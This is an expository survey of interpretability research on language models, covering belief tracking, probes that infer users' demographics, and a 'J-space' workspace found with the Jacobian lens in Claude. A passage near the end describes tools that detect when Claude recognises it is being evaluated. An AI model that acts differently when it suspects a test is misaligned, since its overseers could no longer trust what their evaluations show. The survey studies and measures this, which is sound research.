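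Sahin and colleagues conclude that the middle-layer heads detect divergence between any representation and the current state of the world, and that this signal determines which location later heads attend to. To test this, they computed the average difference between false-belief and true-belief activations in the residual stream after layer 41. On false-belief prompts, 26 later heads normally gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the current one. Subtracting four times the difference reversed this preference, and adding it to true-belief prompts had the opposite effect.

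The model's answers changed less than its attention. Adding the difference lowered accuracy on true-belief prompts from 93% to 64%, while adding a random direction lowered it to 86%. Subtracting the difference on false-belief prompts lowered accuracy only from 97% to 94%, about the same as a random direction. The answers may have changed less because heads in layers 36 to 41 have already started to write the answer into the stream. The evidence for the later heads' role is therefore weaker than the evidence that the three tasks share machinery.

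### One mechanism for beliefs, paintings and the past

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used pairs of sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They trained subspaces of a few dimensions so that swapping the part of an activation inside the subspace between two prompts would change the answer. A subspace trained to change the colour Anna believed in also changed the answer about the real colour, with 87 to 95% of its full effect in three main models. The subspace seems to store a colour without recording whether it is believed or real.

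Another subspace, at the end of the question, separates the two and selects the colour to report. When the team removed it during ordinary runs of OLMo-2 7B, accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size hardly changed anything.

A linear probe on the activation at the colour word in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct predicted with 100% accuracy, at layers 1 to 28, whether the colour came from the belief or from reality. This is not surprising, because attention can copy "believes" to the colour word. But the information is not in the subspace that controls the answer at that word, so the probe's success doesn't identify the part of the activation that the model uses to separate belief from reality.

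Their companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), supports the domain-general account with evidence from other contexts. Subspaces trained on one kind of context, such as "if things were different", also controlled answers about beliefs, paintings and the past. Transfer averaged 0.71 to 0.89 in three models with about 3 billion parameters each, on a scale where a random subspace scores 0 and one trained on the tested context itself scores 1. In one of these models, Qwen2.5-3B, a difference-of-means direction was no better than random directions at changing the answer, so that method alone would have missed the mechanism.

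A model that detects an outdated belief must still identify whose belief it is. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied stories in which two characters each change an object, such as Bob filling a jar with beer and Carla filling a cup with coffee. They found that the model links each character, object and state with markers. It places one copy of a marker with the stored content and another at the later token where the content is used. Attention then finds the content by matching the two copies, a process called a lookback. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal determines whether the model retrieves the old or the current value, and that a lookback then finds the right token.

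### What counts as a psychological structure

Sahin and colleagues' results with photographs and Python lists show that "belief heads" would be too narrow a name for what they found, though it would have seemed reasonable if they had used only the belief stories. Interpreting Zhu and colleagues' most effective direction raises the same problem. The direction marks false statements that a character believes. A false belief is also a mismatch between a representation and the world, so the direction might work on photographs too.

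To justify a psychological label, a study therefore needs a comparison with a matched case that has the same logical structure but no mind. Accurate decoding and successful steering can't replace that comparison, since both were achieved here with a mechanism that isn't specific to minds. The same applies to emotions. A direction should be labeled "fear" rather than "danger" only if it responds more to a frightened person than to an equally dangerous situation with nobody in it.

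A general mechanism can still track beliefs correctly. When the model answers "Elm Avenue", it has used information about what Alice saw. A general mechanism should also help with other tasks in which two states of affairs differ, but there is no reason to expect it to help with desires or intentions that involve no such difference. A model can therefore give the same answers as a person while using a mechanism that, on the standard view of the brain data, differs from the person's. These conclusions rest on three simple story templates and two models, and Sahin and colleagues say that belief-specific circuits may exist alongside the shared ones.

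### Beliefs and implied meaning

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues reported in *On Emergent Social World Models* (February 2026) that reasoning about mental states shares mechanisms with pragmatic understanding, which means grasping what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.68. In 20 of the models, the team then looked for individual coordinates of the layers' outputs that differed between stories about mental states and control stories, and set at most 1% of the coordinates to zero.

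Accuracy fell on both kinds of task, slightly more than when the team removed the same number of the least responsive coordinates. Performance on two general language tests did not clearly drop. However, the team calls the evidence suggestive. They could not establish that the removal damaged pragmatic understanding more than general language ability, and the difference from the control came mainly from two of the four sets of stories.

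This result seems to conflict with Sahin and colleagues' account because one set of control stories was about outdated photographs and other records, and coordinates that respond more to beliefs than to photographs might seem specific to minds. But a coordinate can also respond differently to two sets of stories because one has more people in it. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not report whether removing the coordinates affected answers about photographs. They did find that it harmed entity tracking, the ability to follow where objects are and what state they are in, about as much as it harmed the social tasks.

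The two findings are therefore compatible. Understanding irony often requires comparing what someone says with what is true, so a general mechanism for tracking and comparing states could support both belief reasoning and pragmatics. The findings would conflict if removing the shared mechanism made answers about beliefs and irony worse but did not affect answers to matched questions about photographs and code.

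### What the model encodes about its user

A model also represents the people in its conversations. Claude, for example, represents the emotions of each speaker. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked in Llama 2 Chat 13B for more lasting attributes, namely a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had language models write 13,900 conversations with users from each group, then trained linear probes on the residual stream at every layer.

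One set of probes read the last token of a sentence added in the assistant's voice, "I think the age of this user is", with "age" replaced for other attributes. The other set read the end of the user's last message, just before the model responds. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer and the results of a steering test.

| Attribute (number of groups) | Accuracy, added sentence | Accuracy, user's message | Steering success, added sentence | Steering success, user's message |
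|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (4) | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender (2) | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education (3) | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status (3) | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

Accuracy generally rose with layer depth, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the probes don't simply pick up the raw text. This is weak evidence, because even information about stereotyped words would take some layers to reach the last token. The conversations were also produced under instructions to reflect the user's group, which invites stereotypes.

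Text from real people is a harder test. On comments by 3,044 Reddit users, the gender probe for the added sentence was 85% accurate and the one for the user's message was 70% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. In live conversations with 19 participants, the probes for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, they were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%).

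The pattern across layers is very different for the beliefs, desires and intentions of people in a conversation. In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) ran a model on a negotiation over food, water and firewood, then passed its activations from one layer to a second copy of the model, which answered questions about the negotiators. The table shows accuracy for one of the two negotiators.

| Layer | Llama 3 8B, desires | Llama 3 8B, beliefs | Qwen2.5 7B, desires | Qwen2.5 7B, beliefs |
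|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 24% | 35% | 26% |
| 2 | 41% | 25% | 35% | 28% |
| 6 | 39% | 23% | 33% | 24% |
| 10 | 22% | 12% | 25% | 27% |
| 15 | 8% | 10% | 25% | 22% |
| 20 | 5% | 11% | 22% | 21% |
| 24 | 2% | 9% | 13% | 6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the early layers encode most of this information. A simpler explanation is that activations from layer 0 still contain nearly the whole text, so the second copy of the model can work out the answer itself, while activations from later layers may be in a form it can't process. The method therefore doesn't locate the layer at which a model infers what someone wants. A linear probe has less of this problem because it can do little reasoning of its own.

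To test for causation in the dashboard study, Chen and colleagues added the probes' weight vectors to the stream at layers 20 to 29 while the model answered 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the answers towards two contrasting groups, and GPT-4 had to match each answer to its group, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. The probes trained on the user's message were slightly less accurate but steered better for all four attributes, perhaps because their training examples came from the point where the model prepares its reply.

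Some effects went beyond tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model normally offered direct and connecting flights, but when the researchers steered it towards low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct flights were available. These results show that later layers respond to the directions, but the model may not be attributing low status to the user. The direction could change an answer just by adding associations with poverty.

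The probe's errors in live conversations are some evidence against that explanation. The model kept suggesting dresses to one male participant who had not mentioned his gender, and the dashboard showed that the probe had classified him as female. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases, in which the probe was wrong about the person but matched how the model was treating them.

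## The part of the stream the model can put into words

A probe could show that Llama 2 Chat had classified a male user as female, but not whether the model could have reported this if asked. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the contents of Claude's residual stream that the model can report. They found that these contents make up a small part of each activation, but that much of the model's unspoken reasoning depends on them. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once.

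Most of the results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team numbers its layers from 0 to 100, so a layer number is also a percentage of depth.

### From a small change to a word

The logit lens assumes that an intermediate vector already has the form that the unembedding expects. The Jacobian lens instead measures what the later layers usually do to the vector. Suppose we add a small vector δ to the stream at layer l and token t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that token and, through attention, at later tokens t′. If δ is small enough, the effect is nearly linear:

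```
change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t) δ
```

The expression in brackets is the Jacobian, a square matrix with one row and one column for each dimension of the stream. The entry in row i and column j is how much coordinate i of the final vector changes per unit change in coordinate j of the earlier vector.

A Jacobian from one prompt partly reflects what the model is doing with a concept in that prompt. In a question about how many legs a spider has, strengthening "spider" might mainly raise the score of "8", while in a text about superheroes it would raise other words. Across many texts, the most consistent effect should be that the word "spider" itself becomes more likely, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 passages of ordinary text and over all pairs of positions, then applied the usual final steps:

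```
J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t    over texts, t and t′ ≥ t
scores at layer l = W_U · norm(J_l h_l)
```

If J_l is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. To see what the matrix adds, take a stream of two numbers in which the middle layers store "spider" in the first coordinate, while the unembedding reads it from the second. Leaving out normalisation, the logit lens gives the activation (1, 0) a "spider" score of 0. If the later layers on average add the first coordinate to the second, then

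```
J = | 1  0 |        J (1, 0) = (1, 1)
    | 1  1 |
```

and the score becomes 1. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the two lenses on a sentence about the animal that spins webs, using the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. "Spider" appeared among the logit lens's top tokens only after layer 26, while the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24.

### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

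The tuned lens also inserts a matrix before the unembedding, along with a constant vector:

```
scores at layer l = W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l)
```

Training adjusts A_l and b_l to make the scores match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens the best of the three at predicting the next token from an early layer, but poor at showing intermediate steps. For one question, Claude had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave meaningless fragments below layer 58, then showed "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b_l, which is the same for every text.

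*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Neel Nanda, 2026) attributes the difference to what each method estimates. A trained map learns everything that tends to follow from a concept by the last layer, so if "spider" usually leads to "eight", it will predict "eight". A derivative measures only how a slightly stronger "spider" would change the model's output. This explanation is probably incomplete, because even a small change passes through the later layers, so the derivative includes some of what they compute. Averaging over unrelated texts should remove much of that.

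Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a known concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens was the best at finding the concept in all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. Ten passages of text were enough for it to outperform the other two lenses. Nanda points out that most of its lead over the logit lens came from counting effects on later tokens, since versions restricted to a single token did only slightly better than the logit lens.

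### A small part of each activation

Each row of the matrix W_U J_l is a direction for one token of the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of these directions can produce essentially any activation. To define a smaller set, the team allowed only a few directions at a time and no negative amounts:

```
h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k        every c ≥ 0, k usually at most 25
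```

The J-space is the set of all activations of this form. For example, suppose a two-dimensional stream has three token directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). If k is 1, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The closest point on these rays to the activation (3, 1) is (3, 0). This point is the activation's J-space component, and it accounts for 90% of the activation's squared length. If k is 2, the whole activation lies in the J-space, so the share of an activation that the J-space accounts for depends on k.

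*J-Space* estimates how many directions are active at once by adding them one by one until the next improves the fit less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median was about 25. Together they never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained. The paper notes that this doesn't mean they use a tenth of the dimensions or carry a tenth of the information.

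The team then tested whether Claude's reports depend on this small part. They made a vector for each concept from the activation just before Claude answered a request to talk about it, minus the average for 100 other concepts. A median of only 6 to 7% of a concept vector's variance lay in the J-space. Next, they asked Claude to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item:

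```
c = V⁺h        h ← h + V (c with its two entries exchanged − c)
```

The columns of V are the directions for the two items, and its pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the amount of each in h. An activation with 4 units of "soccer" and 1 of "rugby" would end up with 1 of "soccer" and 4 of "rugby", and nothing else would change.

| Directions used for the swap | New item among the top five outputs |
|---|---|
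| The two token directions | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vectors | 5% |

Even the 5% fell to zero when the team held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values. This suggests that the rest of the vector had worked by changing the J-space in later layers.

Part of this result follows from the method, since the token directions come from measuring what makes the model say each word. The team also made every change the same size. A part with 6.5% of a vector's variance has about a quarter of its length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), so the test compares how effective the directions are at equal size and doesn't measure how much each part contributes at its natural size.

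In another test, the team told Claude that they might have implanted a thought, added the direction for a word such as "lightning" throughout the user's message, and asked what Claude had detected. Claude named the word in most trials. The direction strongly affected the reply only where Claude reported the thought, so it had made the word available without forcing Claude to say it everywhere.

### Changing an unspoken step

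A stricter test is to change one word and check whether a different one changes as a result. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" in the residual stream, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

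Swapping the intermediate concept ("spider") took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer ("8"), as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. If the "spider" direction happened to contain some of the direction for "8", swapping it would change the answer directly, and both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

The team also built difference-of-means vectors for the intermediate concepts without using the lens. Swapping only the J-space part of these vectors changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the rest of each vector changed it in 28%. Holding the J-space fixed reduced the 28% to 6%. These results are better evidence than the sports test that the J-space matters for reasoning, because the model did not have to output the words the team changed.

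The model can also use one direction to answer several kinds of question. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But in a larger test with 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps between number words never worked. Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or in directions that don't match the tokens for numbers. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama represents sums as angles on circles, which a separate direction for each number word would capture poorly.

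### Naming Spanish and writing it

Some tasks use a fact without depending on its J-space direction. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish that didn't name the language, followed by different questions. They replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one at the question's tokens.

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
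| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | continues in Spanish | continues in Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar for all eight passages. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in every task, so reading the activations alone would not have revealed which tasks depended on it. One weakness in the design is that the team changed the question but left the passage intact, so the model could still have used "Spanish" in the J-space at the passage's tokens when it continued the text.

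A second experiment avoids this problem by changing every token. Claude read text with lines of a fixed width and either continued it, stated the length of a line, or gave the first letter of that number. When it continued the text, it broke lines in the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When it had to state the length, numbers appeared. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the stated length from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but didn't move the line breaks. Claude therefore tracks line length outside the J-space and brings it in when a question requires it.

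Instructions can also change the J-space without changing the rest of the representation. When the team asked Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens's ranking, but a probe for real Python code hardly moved once its J-space component was removed. Verb tense showed the reverse pattern. A past-tense sentence raised the corresponding probe by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. A linear probe can therefore detect a property that is not in the part of the stream the model reports from.

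### What ablation spares and impairs

To see what Claude can do without its J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active token directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to output, to avoid just blocking its answer. Widening the band made the ablation stronger.

Even heavy ablation had almost no effect on how well Claude answered multiple-choice questions, classified sentiment, judged whether sentences were grammatical, or found answers in a passage. Accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell to near zero. Performance on summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets fell below that of the intact Haiku 4.5. Ablation reduced performance on mathematics problems much less when Claude could write out its steps, probably because it could then read the intermediate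 results from its own text.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks the model could still do as automatic and the others as needing flexible reasoning. But they also suggest defining "automatic" as independent of the J-space, which would make the claim true by definition. The format of the answers could also explain the difference. Most of the tasks the model could still do involve choosing or copying an answer, while most of the others require it to write something new. The token directions reflect words the model might output later, so removing them could disrupt its planning of the text. This doesn't explain why performance collapsed on two-step questions, whose answers are short.

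It is also unclear whether simple recall involves the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't. But scores on TriviaQA also fell below Haiku's, perhaps because many trivia questions describe their subject indirectly.

Ablation also changed how Claude describes experience. With the ten strongest directions removed in layers 38 to 54, Claude still wrote fluently about its own stream of consciousness, but in a detached, mechanical way. Changes of the same size in other directions had little effect. Claude's descriptions of how another person felt, such as someone waiting for bad news, also became flatter. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, and its effect on Claude's self-descriptions is not evidence that they are accurate.

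### Three bands of layers

The lens doesn't show meaningful words at every depth. Gurnee and colleagues divide the layers into a sensory band up to about layer 38, a workspace band from there to about layer 92, and a motor band at the end. They first compared the tables of similarities between token directions at different layers, much as Hollowell compared tables of emotion vectors. The tables fell into three blocks, and four other measures changed at roughly the same places:

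| Measure | Sensory | Workspace | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top tokens include the model's next token | almost never | slowly rising | rises steeply |
| Excess kurtosis of the scores | near zero | high | falls |
| How long a top token stays on top as the text continues | near chance | long | falls towards chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the token directions span | small | large | slightly larger |

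Excess kurtosis measures how far a few scores stand out from the rest. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

```
average of ((score − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3
```

which is zero for a bell curve and large when a few scores are extreme. The middle band therefore has a few clearly favoured words that persist over several tokens and mostly aren't the next word. In the motor band, the lens mostly shows the word that the model is about to produce.

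The sensory band does contain information. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes could separate true statements about cities from false ones by layer 4 of 32. The Jacobian lens may fail in early layers because its linear approximation has to cover most of the network, or because the model does not yet represent this content in a form it can put into words.

To look for the first boundary without the lens, the team mixed the input embeddings of two country names in sentences such as one about where someone's sister wanted to visit:

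```
input = (1 − α) · embedding of B + α · embedding of A
```

In early layers, raising α moved the activation gradually from B towards A. From about layer 38, the activation stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This is evidence that processing really changes at that depth. But abrupt switches may not need a workspace, since Gupta and colleagues saw similar jumps between days of the week in the output of Llama 3.1 8B.

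### Concepts longer than one token

The Jacobian lens has directions only for single tokens. "Photosynthesis" takes several tokens, so when Claude had to think of it to answer a question, the lens showed only "phot". The readout also doesn't show how its words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together whether or not the model has linked the number to the animal. Zhang and McCoy raise a similar problem for plain sums of concept vectors.

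Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the method with a template lens covering about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude wrote passages that ended just before w would naturally appear. The direction for w is

```
t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)
```

where μ_w is the average activation at the ends of those passages, μ is the average over all words, and Σ is the covariance of the activations. The small term λI keeps the inverse stable. This is a difference of means, adjusted so that directions in which activations vary a lot count for less. It worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens got worse as words got longer. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven", for example, changed the composer's nationality from Russian to German. Like the tuned lens, however, the template lens sometimes skipped ahead to the answer.

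Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe activations in whole sentences. One model turns an activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. An accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that the text is true, because the two models train together and the second can learn to use invented details. To test whether the descriptions detect when Claude recognises an evaluation, the developers steered the model towards or away from that recognition, rewrote tests to look more like real use, and compared tests with ordinary conversations. The rewriting reduced the signs of recognition but didn't eliminate them. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the three checks with a score from the Jacobian lens and got broadly similar results. In the same transcripts, their score distinguished positions that the autoencoder method had flagged from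 the others with an AUROC of 0.853.

This agreement covers only one property, and the two methods disagreed in other cases. In one conversation, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at night, and Claude answered in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Claude took the user to be Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, but the Jacobian lens showed no Russian-related words that early. The comparison can't show which method was right, because it used the autoencoder's findings as the correct answers.

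### Results on other models

Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to review the paper, is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a shared set of directions, but is less sure about the J-space's finer properties. Nanda and two students repeated parts of the work on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 passages to compute the lens.

| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Prompts in several languages | held, for both reading and swapping |
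| Prompts with typos | held |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | moderate success |
| Swapping the item the model reports | weak effect in the expected direction |
| Bands of layers | four or five, less distinct |
| Two-step factual questions | swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | failed |

Nanda counts this as a replication of the core claims and suspects that the failures came from the experiments or Qwen's weaker abilities. The result for two-step questions matters most, because such questions provided the strongest evidence in Claude that the J-space is part of the reasoning. Nanda suggests that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. "Paris" may be close to "France" plus a general direction for capital cities, so the model wouldn't need to identify the country first.

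Results from Qwen also hint at what single-token directions might miss in English. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases such as "what does it mean", and these tokens ranked high at the ends of ambiguous sentences and lines of poetry. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, though Nanda calls these findings preliminary.

In a test on two GPT-2 models, with 124 and 355 million parameters, the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token in all 11 layers tested of the smaller model and in 22 of 23 in the larger. This is weak evidence about the J-space, since Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens is also worse at this task in Claude. But the Jacobian lens also did worse on the following five tokens, which is closer to its purpose. Neither measure tests whether the lens finds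 unspoken intermediate steps, so it might still be useful for that in GPT-2.

### The comparison with the brain

According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain without our awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all these processes can read. People can then report it, reason with it and use it for new purposes. Philosophers call this availability "access consciousness", to distinguish it from subjective experience.

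The J-space resembles such a workspace in its uses and its small size. Claude's layers also respond unusually strongly to it. In the workspace band, the next MLP block responded up to about ten times as strongly to a token direction as to a random one. A small group of attention heads specialises in copying these directions between tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues switched those heads off, Claude's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, but it reported implanted thoughts in 9% of trials, down from 54%.

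Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare these results with the brain version of the theory, which they helped develop. They look for two properties in a conscious machine: globally available information and the ability to monitor itself. They find strong evidence of the first in Claude and early signs of the second.

The signs of self-monitoring seem to come from post-training. In the Tylenol prompt, the user reports that the pain has gone. Before the user's message ended, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the large dose in the post-trained model, but only words such as "pain" and "feels" in the base model. When the team told the models not to think about something, the thought usually appeared anyway, and "damn" appeared with it in 82% of trials in the post-trained model and 30% in the base model. Gurnee and colleagues caution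 that "damn" may be a response to the instruction rather than to failing to follow it.

In the brain, information enters the workspace abruptly or not at all, which researchers call ignition. Dehaene and Naccache asked for evidence of ignition, and the experiment with mixed country names partly provides it. They also questioned the figure of 25 active concepts, since people can hold only three or four items in mind. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, the lens showed about six at a time across the workspace band, and only one or two in any single layer. When all the words were animals, it showed nearly the whole list early on, including animals Claude hadn't read yet, so many active directions can represent a single idea.

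Gurnee and colleagues tested deliberate control by describing a trip with croissants and the Louvre, then asking Claude either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing "France" in the early part of the workspace band hardly affected Claude's ability to name the country, but made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. Dehaene and Naccache compare this with the prefrontal cortex's role in holding back an automatic response.

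The brain and the transformer also differ greatly. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, while a transformer passes information through its layers only once per token, though the model can extend its reasoning by writing text and reading it back, and attention can retrieve earlier content when needed, as it seems to do with emotions. The theory also predicts that some neurons are dedicated to the workspace, while the J-space shares its coordinates with everything else in the stream. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body to give it feelings of pleasure or pain, and no lasting memory of its conversations.

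Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache hold that information becomes conscious simply by entering the workspace, and they expect the apparent mystery of experience to fade as scientists explain how the workspace works. Other theories tie consciousness to the physical or biological makeup of the brain. If one of those theories is right, no experiment on the J-space could show that Claude is conscious.
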